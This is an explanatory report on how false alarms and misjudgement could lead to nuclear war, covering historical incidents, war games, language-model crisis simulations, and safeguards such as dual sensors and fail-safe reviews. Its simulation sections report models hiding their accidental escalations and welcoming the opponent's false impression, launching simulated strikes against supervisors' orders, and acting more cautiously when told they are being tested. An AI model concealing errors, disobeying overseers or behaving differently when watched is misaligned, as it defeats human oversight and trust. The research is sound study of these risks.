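Some historians object that no war has clearly begun by accident. An error can cause a crisis, but someone still has to choose war, and leaders have strong reasons to look for an innocent explanation first. The cases above fit this view. Moscow protested in 1979, Perroots advised against a response in 1983, and Pakistan did not go to war over the BrahMos. 19FortyFive, a defence news site, draws on Miles's work to argue that using Able Archer as the standard example of how misjudgement could start a nuclear war misrepresents what both sides did.

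The disagreement is partly about what counts as an accident. If a president retaliated for an attack that never happened, a historian could call the result a war of choice, while an engineer would blame a faulty sensor. The objection is stronger against the idea that a machine could start a war by itself than against the idea that a leader could choose war because of a false report.

The sample is also small. Miles, who rejects the Able Archer story, stresses that so few cases of this kind are known that reinterpreting one can change the overall picture. If there had been ten equally dangerous incidents and none had led to war, the true chance of war per incident could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 50 incidents, it could still be nearly 6%. The peaceful record is good evidence that such errors do not usually lead to war, but not that the risk is negligible.

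Earlier restraint may also have depended on conditions that are changing. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) credits "successful, and sometimes barely successful" management of a high risk with keeping the Cold War's smaller conflicts from growing into a war between the great powers. That management relied on communication between the rivals, an understanding of each other's nuclear red lines and hours in which to decide. The paper says AI could shorten the time for decisions, although it might also provide better tools for managing a crisis.

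Petrov and NORAD's officers rejected false warnings within minutes. They only had to judge whether missiles were coming, and they could compare the warning with other sensors or with what they expected an attack to look like. Working out why a rival has put its bombers on alert usually takes longer, because the answer may depend on a diplomat reaching someone who knows the reason.

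## What do war games and simulated crises show?

Researchers use war games to study how a rival would interpret an unexpected alert, because they cannot start a real crisis to find out. Players act as leaders or commanders, receive a scenario and choose what to do, and the organisers watch how one side's choices affect the other's. In recent years researchers have also given these roles to language models, which can play far more games than human experts have time for.

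### People in charge of automated forces

Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, ran a war game with automated forces on every side and described it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China dominated its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, according to *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), a RAND interview with Wong. The organisers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate just as quickly.

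In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve. This is risky because a commander who switches a missile battery to automatic to show resolve also removes the person who might catch a false alarm. But RAND called the work exploratory, and one game can't show what the same players would have done with crewed forces.

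The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Stanford's Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. According to Breaking Defense, the expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for such craft even if China rejected or broke them. This conclusion is expert opinion, and the game did not measure whether the rules would work.

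*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes war games designed more like an experiment. The 580 players acted as leaders of a fictional nuclear-armed state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether a group had a cyber weapon that could attack the rival's nuclear command and control, and whether its own system was vulnerable to such an attack.

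Players who feared their own system was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The researchers saw more danger in groups that had the cyber weapon, because confidence in it encouraged them to attack the rival's nuclear forces. To a lesser extent, vulnerability also encouraged groups to automate launches or delegate launch authority in advance. Leaders who distrust their equipment may therefore hold back at first but make changes that leave fewer people to stop a later error.

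### The first tests of language models

Rivera, Mukobi, Schneider and colleagues (2024) had language models run countries. Elbaum and Panter later reused the design and describe it in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). In each simulation, one model played eight nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated early on, but nuclear attacks were rare. The most aggressive model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback.

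Lamparth and colleagues (2024), again including Schneider, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their answers. This comparison is especially useful because the later studies below have no human players.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results for 12 newer models, which Xu and colleagues tested in 2025. Some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

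### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested longer crises in which each side could build or lose a reputation. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

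In each turn, each model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions formed an escalation ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne assigned each action a value between −95 and 1,000, but he gave the models only verbal descriptions.

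| Level reached, as a share of each model's 14 games | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or higher (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14%, both by accident |

At least one side reached 450 or higher on the escalation ladder in 95% of games, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. This seems to include games in which a model only threatened to destroy cities, because the threats at 850 and 950 rank above actual strikes at 450, 575 and 725. A separate measure, also 95%, is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. All-out war occurred three times, but only once because a model, Gemini, had chosen it.

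No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was to return to its pre-crisis positions, and this made up 7% of choices. Nuclear-level actions led the opponent to step down only 25% of the time. Payne finds the lack of concessions "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made models able to escalate but not to give in. The rules probably explain part of it, because they gave a model playing to win good reason to escalate further than its opponent. The side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

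Deadlines changed the results sharply. Nine games were open-ended, with only a general limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat to cities and a final warning). Claude won all six of its open-ended games but two of six with a deadline.

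Payne acknowledges that he did not test deadlines separately from the scenarios. Some scenarios also threatened the state's survival, which alone could have made the models more aggressive. But one was a contest over mineral deposits, and GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games and won them, so the deadline probably mattered. However, the deadline limited the number of turns left to play, whereas a president would have only a few minutes to think after an alarm.

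### Accidents that nobody explained

Payne also simulated unintended actions. When a model chose an action at 125 or above, the program sometimes replaced it with one that was one to three rungs higher. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. That model received notice of the accident, but its opponent saw only the resulting action.

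Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games, both times because of an accident. It had chosen a final warning in one and several limited strikes in the other, but the accidents turned these into attacks on the enemy's capital and cities.

The prompts invited the models to consider revealing an accident, but none did. Some wrote in their private reasoning that the opponent's false impression could be useful. The opponents treated accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances.

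It was reasonable for the opponents to assume that every nuclear-level action was intended, since with accident rates of 5% to 15% they would have been right at least 85% of the time. It is more worrying that the models that had the accidents did not disclose them, because only those models had the information about what had happened. In June 1980, US Secretary of State Edmund Muskie at least answered the Soviet ambassador's questions about the American false alarms.

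### The same question, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for a single recommendation instead of having them play a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure.

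The researchers gave each prompt five times to eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The researchers did not mark any answer as correct. Their main score was the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force, with each scenario counting equally.

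| Escalation scenarios | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Answers recommending a nuclear threat or use | ERNIE, 8% | GLM, 23% |
| Prompts with the same answer all five times | DeepSeek, 25% | Gemini, 72% |
| Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers | Gemini, 13% | DeepSeek, 42% |

Across all models, the five answers to each escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. Two command posts that gave the same model the same facts could get opposite advice, with one told to threaten nuclear war and the other to hold back. But consistent advice isn't always cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

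On average, models also recommended a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference is not necessarily bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use.

Every model in the benchmark recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher in every deadline game it played in Payne's study. Although the versions of Claude and Gemini differed between the studies, GPT-5.2 was the same in both, so the set-up probably explains much of the gap. Unlike Payne's games, the benchmark had no opponent to beat or territory to win. Neither figure is a forecast of what a model would advise in a real crisis.

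### Can better instructions prevent escalation?

Elbaum and Panter consider calls to restrict language models in national security premature, because simple changes can make the models less aggressive. They ran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' study with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Each action had a score, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack.

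One change lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Another had the model write private thoughts before acting, either about balancing its aims against the risks or about ways to de-escalate.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
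| Think about aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation instruction stopped nuclear attacks altogether. Adding a summary of research on escalation to the prompt helped much less, cutting the average score by 8%.

The researchers ran each version ten times on one small model. They argue that this was a hard test because a model with so little safety training should be more difficult to restrain. That is plausible, but larger models may respond differently. The score also doesn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims or defended themselves, so a model could get a low score by failing to respond to a real attack, much as a warning system can give fewer false alarms but miss real missiles.

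Lowering the temperature can also make a model's advice more consistently aggressive, because it makes the most likely answer more likely, even when that answer is to attack. A lower temperature would probably have raised the 43% agreement in the benchmark, which Jensen and colleagues ran at a temperature of 1.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, found an even stronger effect from a single sentence. He asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied whether the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost were high or low, and gave each model all 32 combinations ten times. He then repeated the experiment with an added sentence telling the models that he was testing them "for alignment with human values".

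When the prompt mentioned a test, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing. The models mainly gave less weight to the chance of success and public support, and did not clearly give more weight to civilian deaths. Chupilkin stresses that this shows only a change in behaviour, not deception. If a safety test's prompt says it is a test, the model could therefore look more cautious than it would be in use.

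The two studies support the claim that users can restrain a model with a few words, but also suggest that users could undo that restraint just as easily. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points. Three of the eight models showed a clear increase, and none showed a clear decrease. In a real crisis, officials who believed they faced such threats would probably describe them in their prompts.

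### Would the results hold in a real crisis?

Critics can fairly object that fictional states and point scores are very different from real politics. Payne replies that he made the scenarios artificial on purpose, and that games are useful if researchers first check where models reason as people do. His study has no human players, so it can't make that check. He did have each model play both sides, and their styles still differed, which makes it less likely that they were just acting out the Cold War.

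*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested AI models on the early stages of the 2026 war in the Middle East rather than on fictional states, giving them only the information available at each moment. The models reasoned fairly well about military positions and supplies, but were less reliable when several governments had unclear political aims. Working out why a rival has raised its alert also involves judging unclear political aims.

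Human players in a war game know that nobody will die. Payne suggests that fear may have helped keep leaders from using nuclear weapons, and that models may not inherit it. He also considers another explanation, that the human taboo against using them is weaker than it looks because no crisis has yet tested it hard enough.

The lack of real stakes in a simulation matters less when the model being tested only gives advice, because the model would have nothing to lose in a real crisis either. The leader reading its advice would have something to lose, but none of the language-model studies above tested a model and a human leader together. Jensen and colleagues list this as work still to be done. Experiments on people's reliance on AI advice have paired people with AI, but for simpler tasks such as identifying aircraft.

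All three of the models in Payne's tournament have newer successors, as he expected. Results for GPT-5.2 may not apply to them, and even models of the same generation played very differently. The newer models in Chupilkin's study were also sensitive to wording, so this weakness probably persists in newer versions. His test collected only single answers, so it did not show how the models would behave in a long crisis against an opponent.

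### When the warning itself is wrong

Most of these studies tell the players or models what is happening and then measure what they choose to do, so they don't test whether the players or models would recognise a false alarm, in which the information itself is wrong. NORAD's officers exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980 by asking for more information, an option that Jensen and colleagues acknowledge their benchmark lacked. A model that would have asked for data from a second sensor had to decide immediately whether to escalate and with how much force.

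None of the studies here varied how reliable a warning was. Among the games with human players, Schneider's came closest because some groups had reason to doubt their own command system, but that kind of doubt is different from having to decide whether missiles on a screen are real.

One of Payne's scenarios did include a warning of attack, in which intelligence agencies reported "with high confidence" that the opponent was in the last stages of preparing a nuclear strike. The published text gives no separate briefing for each side, so both leaders apparently received the same warning. If so, it was false for both at the start, because neither had yet chosen to do anything.

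Claude began one of these games by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, and pointed out that another part of its briefing described the intelligence as only moderate, "with significant gaps". In another game, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war on the fourth turn. The threat had become real by then, because GPT-5.2 had issued final nuclear warnings three turns in a row and had used nuclear weapons. Two of the tournament's three all-out wars happened in this scenario.

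The warning alone should not be blamed, because both leaders also learned from the scenario that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. To isolate the warning's effect, Payne would have needed matching games with the same report from a less reliable source, or with no report.

*Age of LLM* (2026) describes a strategy game between language models that could have tested how they respond to warning of a nuclear attack, but its early-warning signal did not go off in any match. The signal worked only if a player could already see an enemy missile silo. In 46 matches that ended with a nuclear launch, the losing model never fired back, because it did not know that a weapon was on its way. The paper leaves open whether a working signal would lead the side under attack to launch in return.

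## Which design features stop a false alarm from doing harm?

NORAD's officers could check a second sensor in 1979 and 1980 because engineers had given the command posts more than one source of data. Other safeguards work later, inside the computers, on the operator's screen or through rules about who may act. Each has drawbacks, and some have caused false alarms.

### At the sensor

The earliest safeguard is dual phenomenology, which means checking a warning with two different kinds of sensor. Sunlight on clouds can set off a false launch warning from an infrared satellite, but a radar would find no missile to track. Waiting for the second sensor delays confirmation of a real launch by some minutes.

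The rule works well only if the two sensors have little in common. Engineers can check this by listing everything that both depend on, such as power, communications, software and training data. The American system had a shared dependence in 1980 because, as Hart and Goldwater explained, the radars that tracked intercontinental missiles reported only to NORAD. Strategic Air Command therefore relied on NORAD's computers for the radar half of the evidence. Removing that dependence would have meant paying for more lines and computers.

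Separate computers can also disagree when nothing is wrong. In 1985 GAO found that NORAD's computers processed data differently from those of other commands. Different software has an advantage, because one programming error is unlikely to affect both systems. But disagreement between displays was one of the officers' best clues to the fault in June 1980, and officers may stop treating it as a sign of a fault if it often happens without one.

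A machine-learning classifier needs a further check for readings unlike anything in its training data. The classifier turns each reading into a list of numbers, and the check measures how far that list is from those of the training examples. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the check marks the reading as unfamiliar and sends it, unscored, to a person. This might have helped with the unusual glare that caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983. If the check flagged 1% of the 6,500 possible missile events that US Space Force staff track each month, they would examine about two extra readings a day.

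The system could not simply discard unfamiliar readings, because a real nuclear attack would be unfamiliar too. The check for unfamiliar readings would also have missed the false attack of November 1979, which came from a realistic scenario and would have resembled the simulated attacks in any training set.

### Inside the computers

The repairs after June 1980 concentrated on message preparation, where a faulty circuit had turned zeros into 2s. NORAD added programs that tracked each message through this stage and checked that the output matched the input.

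It also added a cyclic redundancy check, a standard way to detect corrupted data. The sender calculates a short number from the contents of a message and sends both. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. With a 16-bit check number, about 1 in 65,000 randomly garbled messages would still pass. The sender must calculate the number before the message can be corrupted. If NORAD's equipment had calculated it after the circuit corrupted the message, the number would have matched the false attack data.

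The most effective repair was probably the simplest, which was to change the message NORAD used to test its lines. NORAD replaced a blank attack warning with a message that reported only the state of the communications. The new message had no space for numbers of missiles, so the same fault could not have turned it into a false attack warning. But the old message had also constantly tested the format that a real warning would use. The new one tests only the line, so NORAD would have to test the warning format separately or risk missing a real attack.

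After the November 1979 alarm, NORAD built a separate test facility to keep test data out of the live system. The facility was a working copy of the warning computers and cost $16 million, according to GAO. Officials approved it in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur.

GAO's conclusion is reasonable for tests of NORAD's own software. However, the facility would not have prevented the two errors of March 1980, when test data came in from a radar station and a satellite ground station. It would not have helped much with the June fault, because the defect was in one physical circuit and a copy of the system would have had a different circuit. To find the fault, NORAD ran the suspect equipment while it was still connected to the command posts, which sent them a second false attack warning. NORAD switched to its standby computer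 only afterwards. If it had switched first and disconnected the suspect equipment, the bomber crews would probably not have started their engines on 6 June.

### On the screen

On 3 June NORAD's officers could not see the false numbers they were sending. Repairs afterwards gave them a display of outgoing messages and put monitors on the most important lines to sound an alarm whenever a real missile warning went out. These changes would have helped the officers find the source sooner, but they might not have changed the first minutes much, because Strategic Air Command had telephoned NORAD almost at once and heard that it had no sign of a launch.

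Operators also need to see the basis for a computer's conclusion. MIT Technology Review reports that Patriot's control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) says that in the Tornado case, the Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The symbol did not show how broad a rule the computer had used to classify the aircraft.

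The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. It could query the aircraft only in the encrypted mode, so the aircraft's failure to reply was weaker evidence than it seemed. A display that distinguished "no reply" from "unable to ask" would have shown the crew this. But more detail means extra work for a crew with a minute to decide, and the crew of the Vincennes misread an altitude that their consoles showed correctly.

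A display should also show accurately how likely each track is to be real. A confidence score is well calibrated if about 90% of the tracks scored at 90% turn out to be real. Engineers can check this on thousands of routine tracks but not on a nuclear attack, because they have no examples of one.

Designers could avoid this by having the screen show only how strongly a reading points to an attack, and letting people who know the political situation estimate the base rate. In the earlier Bayes example, the screen would show that such an alarm was 135 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one. That figure stays the same in peacetime and in a crisis. But an official who hears "135 times" may think an attack is almost certain.

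Displays should also show when sensors disagree. If a satellite triggers an alarm but radar detects nothing, a safer display would show both results separately, rather than merge them into one figure, and note that the radar should have detected something by now. But during a real attack, an enemy could jam one sensor to create a disagreement and slow the response.

### Before anyone acts

Staged conferences slow the response to a false alarm by requiring more senior people to agree before forces do anything drastic, but they can also trigger precautions. On 3 June the Pacific Command's aircraft took off because a threat assessment conference was under way. It would be safer if officers could hold the conference without moving any forces.

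NORAD also changed its procedure so that its commander released every outgoing warning. This means a person judges each warning before it goes out, but it adds some delay and relies on one officer. Hart and Goldwater also wanted the people who judge whether an attack is under way to be separate from those who direct the response. They found little formal study of the question, but nobody they spoke to disagreed.

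Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the bomber and tanker crews at any indication of attack. It changed the rule so that, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors. Under the new rule, the crews would probably have stayed where they were on 3 and 6 June, because the direct data showed no missiles. However, the comparison uses up some of the few minutes that bombers have to escape, and the senators had called the engine starts prudent.

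Precautions do less harm if commanders can reverse them and a rival is unlikely to notice them. Sending crews to their aircraft is easier to undo and harder to see than launching them, but it leaves more bombers on the ground if the attack is real.

### What changed on Patriot

Air-defence crews have less time for conferences, so safety depends heavily on what the weapon may do by itself. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that one Patriot crew left their battery in automatic mode while they took cover, and it targeted an American F-16. If automatic mode had switched off when nobody was at the controls, this would not have happened, but the battery would have been undefended when its crew expected to be hit.

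After the Tornado's loss, commanders put launchers on standby as a safeguard. This failed because one order both readied the launchers and allowed the computer to fire. Separate commands for "ready" and "fire" would have removed the ambiguity.

The Air Force then went much further and barred Patriot from firing without Air Force permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this in effect removed Patriot from combat, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask permission. Iraq fired no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop, so the restriction did no harm, but in another war it could have let real missiles through.

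The Defense Science Board (2005) preferred to change how the crew and the machine worked together. The software suited heavy missile attacks, whereas nearly everything in the sky over Iraq had been friendly. The board recommended:

- more control for operators, with new software, displays and training to support it
- a repair of the encrypted identification system, which had also performed badly in exercises
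- better sharing of data between air-defence systems
- safe corridors for returning aircraft

It was "puzzled" that the identification problem had never won enough support for a lasting fix. In 2024, USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet after faults in both identification equipment and a data link, which suggests that American forces still had not solved this kind of problem two decades later.

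The Tornado's crew had a procedure for flying without working identification equipment, but they didn't know that theirs had failed. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended a test of the equipment after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. Both measures are cheap compared with an aircraft, and neither makes a battery slower to fire at a real missile.

The RAF's inquiry also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the battery's crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. A compulsory pause might therefore have saved the Tornado, but a real anti-radiation missile could have hit the battery during that pause. Switching off the radar might have been a better response, since these missiles home in on its signal. If the alarm was false, nobody would have died, though the battery could not have detected other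 missiles while the radar was off.

According to Hawley, the Army had accepted by 2017 that the system was not always right. It had added oversight to firing decisions and taught trainees how to question a classification. But training had not become much longer, and crews testing new software still made similar errors, particularly when events departed from the script.

### What should the system do when its data conflict?

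Engineers try to give dangerous machines a safe state to enter when something goes wrong. A lift that loses power stops. For nuclear weapons, the safe state is to hold fire. A warning system has to keep running, so its safe state is to report that its data conflict, switch to a backup and leave the alert level unchanged until someone resolves the problem.

NORAD's reported practice of treating an unexplained sensor failure in a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack would have made a false alarm more likely to do harm. In 1981 GAO described an urgent need for a power supply that would keep NORAD's computers running through an interruption. The command centre still did not have one in September 1985, so an ordinary power cut during a crisis could have looked like sabotage.

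Holding fire can be dangerous in air defence, because a missile the battery fails to intercept may kill the people it protects. A safe state is much easier to find for a planned strike on a building. Software could block a target from the list until someone had checked any intelligence past a certain age. Officials reportedly ignored alerts about old intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab, and a lock would have been harder to ignore. The drawback would be fewer strikes in the first hours of a war.

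### Which feature would have caught which error?

| Incident | Would probably have caught or contained it | Would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | A second kind of sensor | Message tracing, because the radar really did receive an echo |
| Mount Hebo, 1979 | A second radar covering the same area | A separate test system |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Separate test and live systems; direct sensor data | Comparing NORAD's figures at different posts, which all matched |
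| NORAD, June 1980 | An idle message without missile numbers | Better sensors |
| Oko, 1983 | Radar confirmation, after a delay | The computer's own reliability rating |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Delivery of the launch notice to the radar crew | A second sensor, because the rocket was real |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Altitude trend on the captain's screen | Human approval alone |
| British Tornado, 2003 | A narrower classification rule; a warning of failed IFF | An IFF check alone |
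| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Separate "ready" and "fire" commands | Launchers on standby |
| Flight 752, 2020 | A lock on firing without approval | Closer study of the radar display, whose bearings were wrong |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | A clear warning that IFF was not working | The faulty IFF check |

Designers have to choose safeguards before they know what will cause a false alarm, and no feature in the table would have worked in every case. Dual phenomenology, the best known of them, does not help when the alarm is caused by a real rocket that nobody expected or by an operator who misreads a correct display.

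### When a safeguard causes the fault

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents suggests that installing all of these features could backfire. Each new safeguard is one more part that can affect the others in ways nobody foresaw, perhaps too quickly for people to step in.

GAO counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in NORAD's system. Those computers form 3,486 possible pairs, and adding one more computer would create another 84. After the June alarms, engineers inspected over 3,000 wires and corrected errors in the wiring and its documentation. In 1985 GAO found that false events had not stopped and that software changes were difficult because the system's functions were not properly separated.

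Hawley regards the Patriot shootings as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. The loss of the F/A-18 fits particularly well, because it happened only when a false track, an automatic mode and a safeguard added just days earlier combined.

However, Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because any accident supports it and a believer can attribute a long safe period to luck. Extra layers also worked at NORAD, where independent sensors exposed both large computer errors. Hawley points out that people have run complex operations such as air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks with few accidents by staying alert to small signs of trouble. He does not think Patriot units have reached that standard.

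The theory is more useful for choosing between safeguards than for deciding whether to have any. It supports changes that remove a path to disaster or give people more time. The new idle message removed one such path by taking the missile numbers out of a routine signal. Message tracing and line monitors were also worth having, but they added new software and alarms that could go wrong.

### How can engineers test a model without a real attack?

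A machine-learning model adds complexity that nobody can inspect line by line, so engineers have to rely more on testing. The simplest test is to replay old false alarms. Engineers feed the model recordings of sunlight on clouds, falling rocket bodies and corrupted messages, and see whether it reports an attack. They must keep these recordings out of the training data, or the model could learn to recognise the recordings themselves. They can then vary the recordings, for instance by changing the angle of the sun or removing one radar.

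Success on the six famous nuclear false warnings above would prove little, because a model that failed on a fifth of such errors would still have a 26% chance of getting all six right. Engineers would need many more examples, including some that nobody has seen in real life. A model that never raised an alarm would pass every test for false alarms, so engineers would also need to replay real launches and simulated attacks.

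Tests of air defences need plenty of friendly aircraft, because a test with only enemy missiles cannot show how often a crew would shoot at its own side. In 2005 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators that load the real equipment with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

A red team is a group whose job is to make the system fail. It might light fires that imitate a rocket motor, forge an intelligence report or tamper with training data. The best exercises would test the officers as well as the software, because a false signal does harm only if someone believes it. They would also use a separate copy of the system, because test data has often leaked into live warning systems. A red team can't show that it has found every weakness.

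Engineers can also run a new model alongside the old system in what is often called shadow mode. The model receives live data and records what it would have reported, but operators don't see its output. Engineers can therefore test the model under real conditions without the risk that operators will act on its mistakes.

Error rates for rare events take a long time to measure. If a system makes no errors in *n* trials, a common statistical rule puts its true error rate below 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. The Space Force's figures imply about five real missile events a month. Engineers would therefore need about 300 events without a miss, or about five years of data, to show that a model misses fewer than 1% of them.

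Serious false alarms are rarer still. If a developer claimed a tenfold improvement on the rate in 1979 and 1980, when there were four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, it would take about 11 years without a conference to support the claim. Even that record would not show how the model would handle a large attack, or how officers would behave once they could see its advice.

Developers are unlikely to leave a model unchanged for that long. Retraining can alter its answers to inputs unrelated to the intended fix, so a model retrained to ignore a new kind of glare might also start to ignore some missiles. Engineers therefore need to repeat the whole set of tests after each update, a practice called regression testing.

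This is slow even for conventional software. According to DOT&E, a user test of one Patriot software version began in May 2012 and ended in January 2013 with a second round of regression tests. Armed forces could freeze a model and accept its known flaws, or update it often and have less evidence about each version. For nuclear warning, freezing the model is probably better, because officers can at least learn where it goes wrong.

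### Fail-safe reviews

Tests of single components can miss faults that appear only when the components work together. In a fail-safe review, independent reviewers periodically examine a country's whole nuclear weapons system for ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without permission.

Defence Secretary Dick Cheney chartered the committee behind the American review of 1992. Its mandate included assessing whether the command system could both prevent unauthorised use and carry out an authorised order reliably and on time, according to the *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that campaigns for such reviews. These aims conflict because an extra lock or check that stops a mistaken launch can also delay an intended one.

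*Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) reports that the review led to more than 50 steps. Most of the review's findings remain classified, so outsiders can't judge how many of the steps concerned false alarms or how well they worked.

Congress ordered a second review in the defence act for 2022. It covered nuclear weapons, command and control, and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it, according to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*. The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress.

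AI makes it harder to decide what a fail-safe review should cover. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, argues that AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and conventional targeting could shape how leaders interpret a warning, even if the command system itself contains no AI. A review limited to nuclear equipment could miss the danger Shanahan described, in which a machine-written summary passes from conventional into nuclear planning.

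The article also questions three assumptions behind earlier reviews, namely that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. The third was doubtful long before AI, since nobody had tested the warning system against a real attack. AI weakens it further because engineers can't work out what an AI system would do in a new situation the way they can by reading a fixed rule.

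A review that covered AI properly would have to start by listing every model whose output could reach a nuclear decision-maker. It could then trace supposedly independent reports to their sources to see whether they relied on the same model or data. It would also need to find out who can change each model, what tests follow a change, and whether officers could still do their work with the model switched off. Much of the knowledge needed for this is outside government. NTI points out that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials don't understand the models.

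The two American reviews were about three decades apart, which is too slow when companies now replace their leading models within months. A periodic review could set rules for testing and updates, but someone would have to enforce them between reviews.

A country can review its own systems without negotiating with anyone, so this measure is unusually easy to start. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* describes workshops on the idea with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. But governments are likely to keep the results secret, so a review can make a country's warnings more reliable but will probably do little to convince its rivals that the next strange event is an accident.

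## What can governments do so that an error is not answered with force?

Better equipment and fail-safe reviews can reduce the number of false alarms that reach leaders, but some will still get through. Governments can also explain alarming events to rivals, agree on limits to automation, and give leaders more time to judge an alarm.

### How launch on warning uses up the time

Russian missiles would take about 30 minutes to reach American silos, but a president who wants to launch the silo missiles before they are destroyed can't spend all of that time deciding. Satellites and officers need the first minutes to detect and assess the attack, and crews need the last ones to receive the order and launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for checking an attack and weighing a response at 15 to 30 minutes. The president gets only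 part of that window, which is why other estimates give him less than ten minutes.

This deadline exists because silos can't move and Russia knows where they are. Submarines at sea are much harder to find, so a president willing to rely on them could find out whether the alarm was false by waiting to see if any warheads landed.

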